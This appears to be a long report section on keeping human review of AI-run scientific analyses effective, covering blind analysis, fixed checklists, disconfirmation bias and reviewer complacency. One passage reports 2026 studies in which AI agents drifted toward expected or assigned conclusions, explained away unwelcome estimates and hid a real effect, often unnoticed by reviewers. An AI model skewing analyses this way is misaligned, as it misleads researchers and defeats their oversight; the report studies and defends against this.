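The most obvious way to cheat is to open the agent's analysis before writing the plan and copy from it. A log of opened files can show whether a reviewer opened it early. Copied plans also tend to include the agent's oddities. A plan that specified "197 patients" in advance would be suspicious, because nothing in the protocol excludes people for a missing smoking status. The simplest safeguard is to withhold the agent's analysis until the reviewer has submitted a plan. This doesn't work if the reviewer also wrote the agent's instructions and watched it run, in which case someone else should write the plan.

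Vague plans are harder to prevent. A plan such as "standard regression with the usual exclusions" fits almost anything the agent might do. If a reviewer's plans never differ from the agent's analyses, either the agent is very good or the plans are too vague. Requiring reviewers to state a sample size and a number of coefficients helps, because both can turn out to be wrong.

A reviewer can also write a good plan and then explain away every difference in the agent's favour, much as people in the meal experiment seem to have abandoned right answers. This would be visible in the record of differences. Reviewers should correct their own mistakes, such as the one involving the five patients who had withdrawn consent. But if a reviewer has sided with the agent on all of the last 40 differences, a colleague should recheck some of them using the raw data.

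## Checking expected results as hard as surprising ones

The reviewer in the blood-pressure example compared the agent's analysis with a written plan before seeing the direction of the result. Hiding the direction helps because people tend to look hardest for errors in results they didn't expect. In the confounded drug experiment, suppose the laboratory expected the drug to raise the protein level, as Monday's reagent kit made it appear to do. If the technician had used that kit on the untreated samples instead, the flaw would have been the same, but the agent would have reported that the drug lowered the protein by 15 units. Someone would probably have opened the sample sheet that afternoon.

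Disconfirmation bias is the tendency to scrutinise evidence harder when it contradicts one's beliefs. Edwards and Smith (1996) describe the idea as widely accepted among psychologists. A reviewer has more reason to worry about it than about confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and believe evidence that supports one's beliefs. Disconfirmation bias is also distinct from automation bias, since a reviewer who accepts an expected result from an AI agent with little scrutiny may do the same with a colleague's.

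### Stopping when the answer looks right

*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how careful people can end up checking surprising results harder than expected ones. A physicist compares a new result with accepted theory or earlier experiments. If they disagree, the physicist looks for a bug, probably finds one, and keeps searching and fixing until the agreement is acceptable. Each bug may be real, but the physicist stops because the answer looks right, even though the analysis may still contain errors.

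Suppose the accepted value of some quantity is 10 and the true value is 7. An analysis has one bug that lowers the result by 4 and another that raises it by 3, so it gives 6. The scientist finds the first bug, fixes it and gets 10. That matches the accepted value, so the scientist stops checking and misses the second bug.

Ditto and Lopez found a similar pattern in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). People judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. According to Decision Science News, those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept looking for something nice to say. Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues (1986), in *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?*, describe researchers who revise their procedures until they get the result their theory predicts. Revising a procedure used to take days of work, but a researcher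 can now ask an AI agent to try again in one sentence.

Sources disagree about how much physics has been distorted by checking surprising results harder than expected ones. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* points to a set of measurements that agreed with each other and with theory much more closely than their error bars would suggest. But *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) sees no evident bias in some well-known historical plots of measured values. It attributes the big shifts in those plots to new measurement techniques, noting that they coincided with large improvements in accuracy. Experiments that change only the result give clearer evidence.

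### The same methods with different results

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent a short manuscript to 75 reviewers for a journal of behavioural psychology and received 67 reviews. The fictitious study tested whether rewarding children for an activity reduces their later interest in it, an effect that behaviourists strongly denied. All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods. Some saw results that supported the behaviourist view, some saw the same curves with the labels swapped so that they contradicted it, and some saw no results.

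The methods section contained an error that Mahoney hadn't planned. It described the researchers dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible.

| Results shown | Methods rating (0–6) | Recommendation (0–6) | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported the behaviourist view | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Contradicted it | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| None | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |

These percentages come from tiny groups (3 of 12 reviewers, 10 of 14 and 5 of 14). Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' beliefs from their association with the journal rather than asking them. The pattern was less clear in two other groups, which saw ambiguous results. In those groups, 54% noticed the error when the discussion section favoured the behaviourist view and 29% when it opposed it.

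Emerson and colleagues (2010) ran a larger experiment with planted errors. They wrote two versions of a fictitious trial of antibiotics after surgery, one in which a treatment worked better and one in which the treatments did equally well. Both versions contained the same five errors in the same places. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, reviewers at two orthopaedic journals knew that a test manuscript might arrive during the year, but not which one it was.

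The 210 reviewers who responded found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other, or about 8% and 17% of the errors in each. They also gave the identical methods section a higher score in the positive version, and 97% recommended publishing that version, compared with 80% for the other. Some reviewers of the positive version may have noticed an error but not mentioned it because they wanted the paper published anyway. That would still be a problem in a laboratory, because an unreported flaw does as much damage as one nobody noticed.

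However, a positive result isn't the same as an expected one. A surgeon may like reading that a treatment works without having predicted it. And even reviewers who read the less attractive result found only about one error in six, so a laboratory whose reviewers checked welcome results as hard as unwelcome ones could still miss most flaws.

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that advanced science students rated research reports more highly when the conclusions matched their own views, especially if they held those views strongly. Koehler then tested practising scientists who disagreed about extrasensory perception. Ersby (2013) reports in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* that Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, asking them to evaluate a hypothetical telepathy experiment. Only 38% of the parapsychologists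 and 30% of the sceptics replied, but both groups favoured results that matched their beliefs. The sceptics did so somewhat more, although the difference was only marginally significant.

Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect of prior beliefs on evaluations. Doebel and Hassani (2023) report in a conference poster, *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, that these beliefs influenced psychological scientists (graduate students and faculty) more than undergraduates, even though only the scientists could recognise weak experimental results.

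Some later evidence suggests smaller effects. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes a preregistered experiment that found a real but not huge preference for significant results among reviewers. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* found no statistically significant difference in publication rates between submissions with positive and negative results (adjusted odds ratio 1.30, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.96). Those findings concern which papers people approve, not how many errors they find. The evidence on error detection comes mostly from Emerson's experiment and Mahoney's accident.

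### The case for suspecting a surprise

There is a good argument for checking surprising results harder than expected ones. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory's expectations are right 90% of the time, and a flawed analysis is equally likely to agree with them or contradict them. Of the 180 sound analyses, 162 will agree with expectation and 18 will contradict it. The 20 flawed ones will split evenly, with 10 in each group.

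| | Agrees with expectation | Contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 162 | 18 |
| Flawed | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 172 | 28 |
| Share flawed | 6% | 36% |

The 28 analyses with surprising results are about six times as likely to be flawed as the 172 with expected results. If a thorough check takes two hours and finds 80% of flaws, checking the surprising analyses takes 56 hours and finds 8 flaws, or 7 hours per flaw. Checking the expected ones takes 344 hours and also finds 8, or 43 hours per flaw. A reviewer with only 56 hours for thorough checks should start with the surprising ones.

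But half of all the flaws are in the expected results, so a reviewer who checks only the surprising ones can't catch more than 50% of the flaws. If that reviewer detected 80% of the flaws in the results they checked, they would catch 40% of all flaws, the same as the reviewer in the original example.

The argument also justifies only a longer search, whereas Mahoney's reviewers rated identical methods as worse. Of the laboratory's 28 surprising results, 18 are sound, and the laboratory could learn most from these. A reviewer who looks harder at a surprising result and finds nothing wrong should be willing to approve it.

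### Agents that lean towards the expected answer

The calculation assumes that flaws shift results in either direction at random. That is doubtful if the agent knows what answer to expect, and several studies from 2026 suggest that such knowledge can influence agents.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the same data and question but told them to hold opposing beliefs. On one of four topics, some agents believed that immigration increases support for the welfare state and others believed that it reduces support. The researchers asked every agent to analyse the data rigorously and told none to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds, then chose one to report.

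In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results. The gap between them grew as agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and it grew again when they picked a final model. In the immigration analyses, it became 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views on the same question. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

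The agents' notes resemble disconfirmation bias. Two agents got nearly the same small negative estimate from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the model "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and added controls. Adding controls is reasonable, but whether an agent did so depended on whether the estimate supported its position.

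Reviewers couldn't easily have caught this. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports. Panels of human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and for 31 of those, most of the panel found no major methodological error. The experts saw only a summary of the chosen model, about what a journal reader would see, and not the other 99. They also didn't agree with each other very well.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports a different result on a similar question. Telling Claude Code and Codex to adopt an anti-immigration view changed the methods they chose, but not their overall estimates or verdicts. Perhaps the agents in Miao and colleagues' study drifted further because they saw 100 results before choosing one. Miao and colleagues also mention two earlier studies in which directional framing alone had modest effects. So agents don't always produce results that support the requester's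 hypothesis, but they have plenty of opportunity to do so when they search through many results and report only one.

An agent can also lean towards a view that nobody gave it. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents 20,000 synthetic health records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang kept the records identical but labelled the exposure as alcohol, "exposure X" or COVID-19 vaccination. Agents concluded there was an effect most often for alcohol, which they already considered the most likely cause, and least often for the vaccine. The data contained a real effect, which an agent could hide by adjusting for medical visits that came after the exposure. When Yang made the purpose and timing of those visits clearer, the differences shrank but didn't disappear.

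The tendency also varies between models. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found no significant confirmation effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, but found effects of 15 to 44 percentage points in six other models. In the two GPT-5.6 models, the comparison conditions shifted about as much, so the cause may not be confirmation bias. GLM-5 showed a 21-point effect, while its comparison conditions barely shifted.

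This lean toward expected results changes the laboratory's calculation. If 18 of the 20 flawed analyses agreed with expectation, there would be 180 expected results with 18 flaws and 20 surprising ones with 2. Each group would be 10% flawed, so a surprising result would be no more likely to be wrong than an expected one. A scientist who asks the agent to try again after every unwelcome answer also increases the share of flawed analyses that agree with expectation.

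An easy precaution is to ask the agent "does the drug change the protein level?" without saying which answer the researchers hope for. Neutral column names might help with biases the agent already has, but they also remove information it may need, such as which measurements came after treatment.

None of these studies compared how scientists review the same AI-run analysis when its result is expected and when it is surprising. Any estimate of how strongly reviewers would favour the expected version is therefore a guess based on the older experiments with human-written papers.

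### Approving the method before seeing the result

A reviewer can't be swayed by a result they haven't seen, so someone else first removes the estimates, p-values, result plots and written conclusion from the agent's work. The reviewer gets the protocol, raw data, sample sheet, code and list of exclusions, and either approves the method or asks for changes. The laboratory then reveals the result. If anyone wants to change the method after that, they record the reason and report the results with the original method and the changed one.

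*Preventing the ends from justifying the means* considers the same idea for journals, and Mahoney's third group is a small test of it. Reviewers who saw no results rated the methods between the other two groups, as one would hope. But only 36% noticed the impossible division, about half the share among those who saw unwelcome results. That comparison isn't quite fair, because reviewers who saw results also saw a table listing 12 children instead of eight. Still, hiding the result may just make reviewers equally relaxed about everything. They also need specific things to check, such as the sample size in a plan they wrote beforehand.

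The reviewer has to look again once the result is shown, because some flaws are visible only there, such as a negative concentration or an effect ten times larger than anyone has seen. Like a written plan, the procedure won't work if the reviewer watched the agent run. It also can't undo choices the agent made after seeing the results. If the agent tried 100 models and kept the one that fitted the hypothesis, the reviewer will approve a respectable method chosen for a bad reason. Preventing that requires hiding the results from the agent too.

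### Blind analysis

Physicists check expected results as hard as surprising ones by hiding the answer from whoever is doing the analysis. According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), the practice began in particle physics when Luis Alvarez noticed that a reported discovery of free quarks depended on several corrections to the data and on decisions about which runs to accept. He suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks. Stanford News (2015) reported that the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of the method in a 2015 essay in *Nature*. They recommend it to psychologists in a later chapter (MacCoun and Perlmutter, 2017).

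Physicists searching for a rare event can hide the part of the data where it should appear until they have finalized their methods, a technique that *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* calls the hidden signal box. When they measure a quantity, they can have software add a secret number to the answer. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes this hidden offset, which physicists remove just before publication.

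The blood-pressure trial could use an offset in the data. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* points out that blinding needs at least two parties, so a data manager would run it:

1. The manager picks a random number, say +9, and adds it to the final blood pressure of every treated patient.
2. The agent and the reviewer get only the altered file. They settle the exclusions, the model and the checks.
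3. The manager runs the finished code, unchanged, on the original data.

If the supplement really lowers pressure by 5 units, the altered data will show a rise of 4. In a linear regression like this one, the offset shifts the treatment effect by exactly 9 and doesn't change its standard error, so the reviewer can still judge the precision. The manager has to draw the offset from a range wide enough to reverse the effect's sign, and keep the original file where the agent can't open it. Nonlinear models may need a different way of hiding the real result.

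The method of hiding a result has to leave the flaws visible. Shuffling the treatment labels would also hide the result, but in the drug experiment it would leave about six "treated" samples on each day. That would remove the two zeros from the table of treatment by date, which are the only sign of the confound. An offset leaves that table unchanged. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* raises a related concern that blinding can severely inhibit the search for systematic errors.

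Blinding also makes an analysis take longer, and problems sometimes appear after unblinding. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* describes an unwritten rule that physicists should change nothing after unblinding unless people would think them stupid not to. Its example of an exception is a dark matter search in which every candidate appears at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month.

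Blind analysis is least practical in exploratory work, because nobody can hide an answer without knowing roughly where it will appear. *Signal Significance in Particle Physics* makes this point about searches for new phenomena and adds that physicists need access to the data to check that their instruments work. *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* (2021) argues that traditional blinding may be the wrong method for many such searches.

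A laboratory can instead let the agent explore part of the data freely and test what it finds on the rest. Using a third of the 214 eligible patients for exploration would leave about 143 for testing and make the standard error about 22% larger. Splitting the data protects against a lucky choice of model, but not against a flaw that runs through the whole dataset, such as the reagent kit problem in the drug experiment.

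### The same checks for every result

Most laboratories won't blind 200 analyses a year, but they can write down which checks every result will get and have the reviewer finish the list even when the answer looks right. Surprising results can still get additional checks. For the drug experiment, the listed checks might be counting samples by treatment and date, comparing the number of samples with the protocol, reading the reasons for exclusions and rerunning the code on the raw data.

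Suppose the list takes 15 minutes and finds half the flaws, while the thorough check still takes two hours and finds 80%. If flaws are equally likely to push a result in either direction, the options compare as follows.

| Policy | Hours a year | Flaws caught (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough check of surprising results, nothing for the rest | 56 | 8 |
| List for every result | 50 | 10 |
| Thorough check of surprising results, list for the rest | 99 | 13 |
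| Thorough check of every result | 400 | 16 |

On these invented figures, the short list alone catches more flaws in less time than chasing surprises. Moving from the third policy to the fourth takes another 301 hours and catches 3 more flaws, so it is worthwhile only if a missed flaw wastes more than about 100 hours. For most analyses, equal scrutiny probably takes too much time, and it is better to give every result a decent minimum check. This minimum matters even more if the agent is biased towards expected answers. If 18 of the 20 flaws were among the expected results, checking only the surprises would catch one or two flaws, while the third policy would catch about 11.

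When a surprising result prompts someone to think of a new check, such as comparing reagent lots, the laboratory should add it to the checklist and run it on past results that nobody questioned. It should also record how long reviewers spend on each analysis and whether they expected the result. If they finish the checklist in four minutes when they like the answer and twenty when they don't, they probably aren't doing the checks properly on the answers they like.

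A fixed list of checks suits analyses that a laboratory runs often. For a new kind of experiment, nobody knows yet what usually goes wrong, and exploratory work may have no expected result to compare with. The reviewer can still treat the agent's chosen model as a hypothesis and test it on new data.

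## Keeping reviewers attentive after a run of correct results

A list of checks helps only if reviewers still do them after weeks of finding nothing wrong. The reviewer in the hypothetical laboratory sees about four AI-run analyses a week and catches eight flawed ones a year, so the agent seems to make no mistakes for six or seven weeks at a time, on average.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

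The classic evidence that people stop watching a dependable machine comes from a flight simulation. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults steer and manage fuel by hand while supervising a computer that monitored four meters and corrected any malfunction it detected. When the computer missed one, participants had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The computer detected 14 of them in every block for some participants and 9 in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block.

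In the first block, people did about equally well whether the computer's reliability was constant or alternating. From the second block on, those whose computer alternated in reliability caught significantly more of its misses. After the fourth block they caught more than 80%, while the others stayed at a low level. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the same pattern in experiments with 40 people. The gap was substantial after about 20 minutes, but appeared only when people had other tasks to do.

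In the 1992 experiment, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose computer missed 7 malfunctions in every block were no more alert than people whose computer missed 2. Complacency seems to have come from reliability that never changed. The researchers suggest that people form a fixed opinion of a machine early on if it always behaves the same way. In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped detecting malfunctions altogether. People used to constant reliability then improved, but they still didn't catch up with those used to varying reliability.

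Even the more reliable computer missed a malfunction every five minutes on average, so these experiments can't show how six weeks of correct results would affect a reviewer's attention.

### Whether the first failure is special

The first-failure effect that Wickens and colleagues study should matter more in a laboratory, where an agent can go weeks without a visible error. Two experiments with AI output found no sign of the effect, but neither included a long run of correct results. In one of them, the emissions study by Beck and colleagues, whether the first three figures were right or wrong made no meaningful difference.

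Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python to complete six programming tasks with an AI agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, visibly failed the supplied checks on another, and had a silent defect on the other, meaning it passed the checks but broke a requirement. Having just seen the agent fail made no difference overall. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the round's visible failure and 40% of those that came after it.

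The timing may have mattered, however. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after the visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is only a hint, because just six people contributed to the second figure and the two counts total 13 fixes, whereas the overall rate of 40% implies 14. If the pattern holds, a failure makes people more attentive only for the next task, while the laboratory's reviewer goes through about 25 analyses between one catch and the next.

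### Rare flaws, wandering minds and a stricter criterion

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) says that people get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they watch for them. This decline in vigilance may be less of a problem for reviewers of analyses. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in the classic vigilance experiments disappeared quickly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An analysis also stays in view until the reviewer moves on. A reviewer who handles four analyses a week is also unlikely to watch continuously for hours, unless they review a month's work in one afternoon.

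Even a well-rested reviewer can miss flaws simply because flaws are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security staff are susceptible too.

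Researchers disagree about why people miss targets more often when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent finding that rarity raises people's response criterion (how much evidence they need before reporting a target) without reducing their ability to recognise one. Feedback seems to drive the change. People who learn after every answer whether they were right discover that "nothing there" is nearly always correct, so they start to require more evidence. In one set of experiments, novices and experts looked for blast cells (immature blood cells) in images. When the cells were rare, participants' criterion rose if they received feedback, but did not rise significantly if they received none.

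Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss rare targets more often than common ones, to lapses of attention. They analysed data from 60 people recruited online, who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked people whether they had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in most of the analyses.

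These results may not conflict. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback on answers, and a criterion shift is weakest without feedback, so lapses of attention could account for more of the misses. Their evidence is also partly correlational, because they couldn't assign people to daydream. Tiredness might have caused both the daydreaming and the misses.

A laboratory needs to know which of these is happening to its own reviewer. Suppose the reviewer starts the year with the lower criterion described at the start of this report, and their hit rate falls to 40% after a long run of correct results. Either they now need more evidence before flagging an error, or they read 56% of the analyses as carefully as ever and approve the rest unread.

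| Reviewer's state | Flawed caught (of 20) | Sound wrongly flagged (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 14 | 36 |
| Stricter criterion for objecting | 8 | 9 |
| Lapses of attention | 8 | 20 |

Hits fall by the same amount whether reviewers have raised their criterion for objecting or are leaving some analyses unread, but false alarms fall much further if the criterion has changed. Telling reviewers that one analysis in ten is flawed, or that a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, might bring the criterion back down. It would do little for a reviewer who isn't reading 44% of the analyses. That reviewer needs fewer distractions, or checks that nobody can do absent-mindedly. A rest won't help someone who reads every line but has become reluctant to object.

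Laboratories also tend to give reviewers lopsided feedback. A reviewer who flags a sound analysis learns of the mistake within days, after someone rechecks it, but one who approves a flawed analysis may never find out. Nobody has tested how this affects reviewers of AI-run analyses, but judging by the visual-search evidence, it would probably make them more reluctant to object.

### Eleven thousand reviews of AI-written code

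The best evidence from real work comes from software. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. Their 11,429 reviews came from public projects and covered about seven months of 2025. The researchers compared each person's earliest reviews with their latest.

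| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Most of the remaining reviews contained comments without a verdict. Comments per review fell by 22%. A comparison of the first and second halves of each person's reviews shows a smaller rise in approval, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change. Of the four agents with enough reviews to analyse, only Copilot had a clear rise, of 9.1 percentage points. The confidence intervals for the other three included zero.

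Reviewers became more lenient with agents' code but not with human-written code. In January 2025, they approved agents' code less often than human-written code in the same projects (30.7% of reviews against 37.8%). By June, approval of human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, and approval of agents' code was about 10 points higher. However, these figures compare groups of reviews rather than individual reviewers, only 26 of whom had enough data in both periods to be compared with themselves.

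The main gap is that nobody measured the quality of the code, and all the agents received updates during 2025. If reviewers always approved half of the sound pull requests and a tenth of the flawed ones, approval would rise from 28% to 42% if the share of sound pull requests rose from 45% to 81%. That would be a large improvement in seven months, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise.

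Yu and colleagues favour habituation, in which reviewers inspect less after repeated good experiences, over a justified increase in trust as an explanation. They note that the reviewers whose approval rose most also cut their comments most. But part of that link would exist anyway, because a reviewer who approves a change has less reason to comment on it. The median time between a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a growing backlog rather than slower reading, though they did not measure reading time.

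A second paper, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026), looked for signs of habituation in the wording of 10,104 comments. Vocabulary range, the number of references to specific code and the share of comments making a request did not steadily decline. Average length was 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. Together with the June figures, this suggests that reviewers made fewer comments of much the same kind. The paper also reports a rise in approval, which it describes as small. It isn't an independent replication, because it uses the same reviews as the June paper and two of its three authors worked on both. It describes approval of human-written code as having no clear trend, whereas the June paper describes a decline.

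### When checking less is rational

The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* show that it can feel reasonable to stop checking. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 12 regular users of AI tools about times when they had accepted output without evaluating it carefully. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others checked less when the stakes were low or time was short. Some chose to check less, while others noticed only afterwards, including one who was "snapped" back to attention when the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

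Checking less can be sensible, because a check takes time whether or not there is a flaw to find. It is worth doing if

flaw rate × hit rate × cost of an escaped error > cost of the check.

If a check catches 40% of flawed analyses and an escaped error costs 50 times as much as a check, checking saves more than it costs when more than 1 ÷ (0.4 × 50) = 5% of analyses are flawed. In the hypothetical laboratory, where 10% are flawed, each check saves on average twice what it costs.

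The reviewer has caught 8 flaws in 200 analyses, so they think 4% are flawed, when the true rate is 10%. Since 4% is below the threshold, they stop checking. This saves the laboratory 200 checks but lets through 8 more flawed analyses, whose harm is equivalent to the effort of 400 checks. The reviewer was right to compare the flaw rate with the threshold, but they used the rate of caught flaws. Dividing that rate by the hit rate gives the true one (4% ÷ 0.4 = 10%), provided that the laboratory has measured the hit rate, for example with seeded errors.

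Runs of good results mislead reviewers in the same way. If 10% of analyses are flawed and a reviewer catches 40% of those, the reviewer has a 4% chance of catching a flawed analysis each time and a 44% chance (0.96²⁰) of catching none in 20. Each analysis that passes review still has a 6.25% chance of being flawed (0.06 ÷ 0.96), so a run of 20 with no flaws found contains 1.25 flawed analyses on average. These figures assume no false alarms.

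| Hit rate | Runs of 20 that look perfect | Average flaws hidden in such a run |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19% | 0.4 |
| 40% | 44% | 1.25 |
| 20% | 67% | 1.6 |

A less attentive reviewer misses more errors and so sees more runs that look perfect, which seem to justify even less attention. If checks catch only 20% of errors, the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile rises to 10%, so careless checks are barely worth doing. The reviewer may then stop checking altogether, when the better response is to check more carefully.

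*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out how long a check should last. In its model, a reviewer finds a fixed share of the remaining flaws in each extra minute. If finding a flaw takes κ minutes on average, a reviewer who checks for V minutes misses it with probability e^(−V/κ). A flaw takes R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if it escapes. To minimise total time, the reviewer should skip the check when the flaw rate q is below q† = κ ÷ (c − R). Above that rate, the best length is V = κ ln(q/q†).

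Suppose that finding a flaw takes an hour on average, repairing it takes two hours, and missing it leads to 22 hours of lost time. The threshold is again 5%. With a flaw rate of 10%, the reviewer should spend 42 minutes on each analysis, which catches half the flaws and leaves 5% of analyses flawed. If a better agent reduces the flaw rate to 6%, the reviewer should spend only 11 minutes, which saves time but still leaves 5% of analyses flawed.

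Suppose instead that the agent hasn't improved, but a lucky run of correct results convinces the reviewer that it has. The reviewer also spends 11 minutes, and about 8% of analyses go out flawed, or 17 a year instead of 10. In both cases the reviewer spends less time and probably makes fewer comments, so the laboratory has to count the flaws that got through to tell the two cases apart.

Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more while inspecting as closely as before, but in Lijo's model they would inspect less. The fall in comments in the code-review study is therefore weaker evidence of habituation than it looks, and only a count of defects found after approval could settle whether reviewers had habituated.

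The model also suggests that overestimating the flaw rate is safer than underestimating it. When flaws are common enough that both reviewers should check something, underestimating the rate tenfold leads to almost five times as much loss as overestimating it tenfold. Lijo tested parts of the model only on an AI reviewer, so it describes how people should check rather than how they do.

A laboratory may still want to stop checking some routine type of analysis. By Lijo's rule, it would first need about 3 ÷ q† consecutive audits without a flaw, or about 60 if the threshold q† is 5%. Those audits must be thorough enough to find any flaw. With ordinary reviews that catch 40% of flaws, it would need about 150. After only 20 clean reviews of that kind, the laboratory can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a flaw rate as high as 35%. The count should restart with each new version of the agent.

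### Remedies that researchers have tested

**Exposure to failures.** There is some evidence for letting people experience an aid's mistakes in training. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, this reduced errors of omission but not errors of commission. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they began the next three, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%.

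In both rounds, people went beyond the compulsory check in about 92% of cases. But the share of cases in which they produced evidence that could reveal the defect rose from 42% to 57%, and the share in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the experiment had no group that went without the results. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

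A laboratory could train reviewers by giving them a few old analyses, some of them flawed, and then going through what each person missed. The confounded drug experiment would be a good one to include. Preparing the set might take a scientist a few days, and each session an afternoon. If the training fails, it will probably be because reviewers learn to spot only those particular flaws. If they catch every batch problem afterward but are no better at noticing wrongly excluded patients, the set is too narrow.

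The search experiments suggest repeating such sessions. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people received feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as expected if they lowered the response criterion. Slowing people's responses didn't help, and neither did having two people search together.

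Some researchers have gone further and given false feedback, telling people they had missed targets when there were none. A laboratory shouldn't lie to its reviewers, and it hardly needs to, because if they do miss 60% of flaws, telling them so is enough to alarm them.

In the 1993 flight experiments, constantly reliable automation did not make people worse at monitoring when monitoring was their only task. This supports setting aside time for reviews instead of fitting them around experiments and email. The short list of checks described earlier would take about 50 hours a year.

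Protected time may not be enough if the reviewer only watches. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study in which pilots' minds wandered more often when the automation did more of the flying and they did not interact with it. A reviewer who has to predict the sample size or count samples by date is less likely to lose focus than one who scrolls through a finished report. If the notes from protected sessions are no more specific than those from rushed ones, reviewers are probably spending the time on something else.

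### Remedies that are only proposals

Yu and colleagues propose limiting how much of the agents' work any one reviewer handles, but they didn't test this. If complacency grows with each person's experience of an agent, rotating reviewers should slow it. Moving a reviewer to a different agent may not be enough, since approval rose similarly for Copilot, Devin and Codex among people who had reviewed more than one agent, though that comparison rests on few reviewers.

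Rotating reviewers gives each person less evidence of how often the agent fails and less practice with any one assay. If four people share the 200 analyses, each reviews 50 a year and catches two flaws on average, with about a 13% chance of catching none in a given year. A laboratory that rotates reviewers should therefore keep a shared record of every flaw found and have new reviewers read it. If hit rates drop each time a new reviewer takes over, the laboratory is rotating them too quickly.

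**Limits on session length.** The vigilance research makes it plausible that people review worse at the end of a long session, but none of these studies tested a session limit for people reviewing analyses. The 20 minutes from the flight simulator study shouldn't be used as the limit, because that task required constant watching and reviewing an analysis doesn't. A limit of two or three analyses per sitting would cause little delay in a laboratory that reviews four a week. In a busier laboratory it could create a backlog, and reviewers might then rush. A laboratory can check whether reviews get worse during a sitting by looking for fewer flags or vaguer notes on the last analysis.

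Yu and colleagues also suggest a second inspection when one person has approved many pieces of work in a row. The right length for such a run is hard to choose. The hypothetical laboratory's reviewer flags 17 analyses a year, rightly or wrongly, and approves the other 91.5%. If flags fall at random, that reviewer will have at least one run of 20 approvals in more than 90% of years, so a run of that length is little evidence of inattention. A run of 50 would occur in only about 15% of years, but it takes three months to build up, and the reviewer would approve about three flawed analyses in that time.

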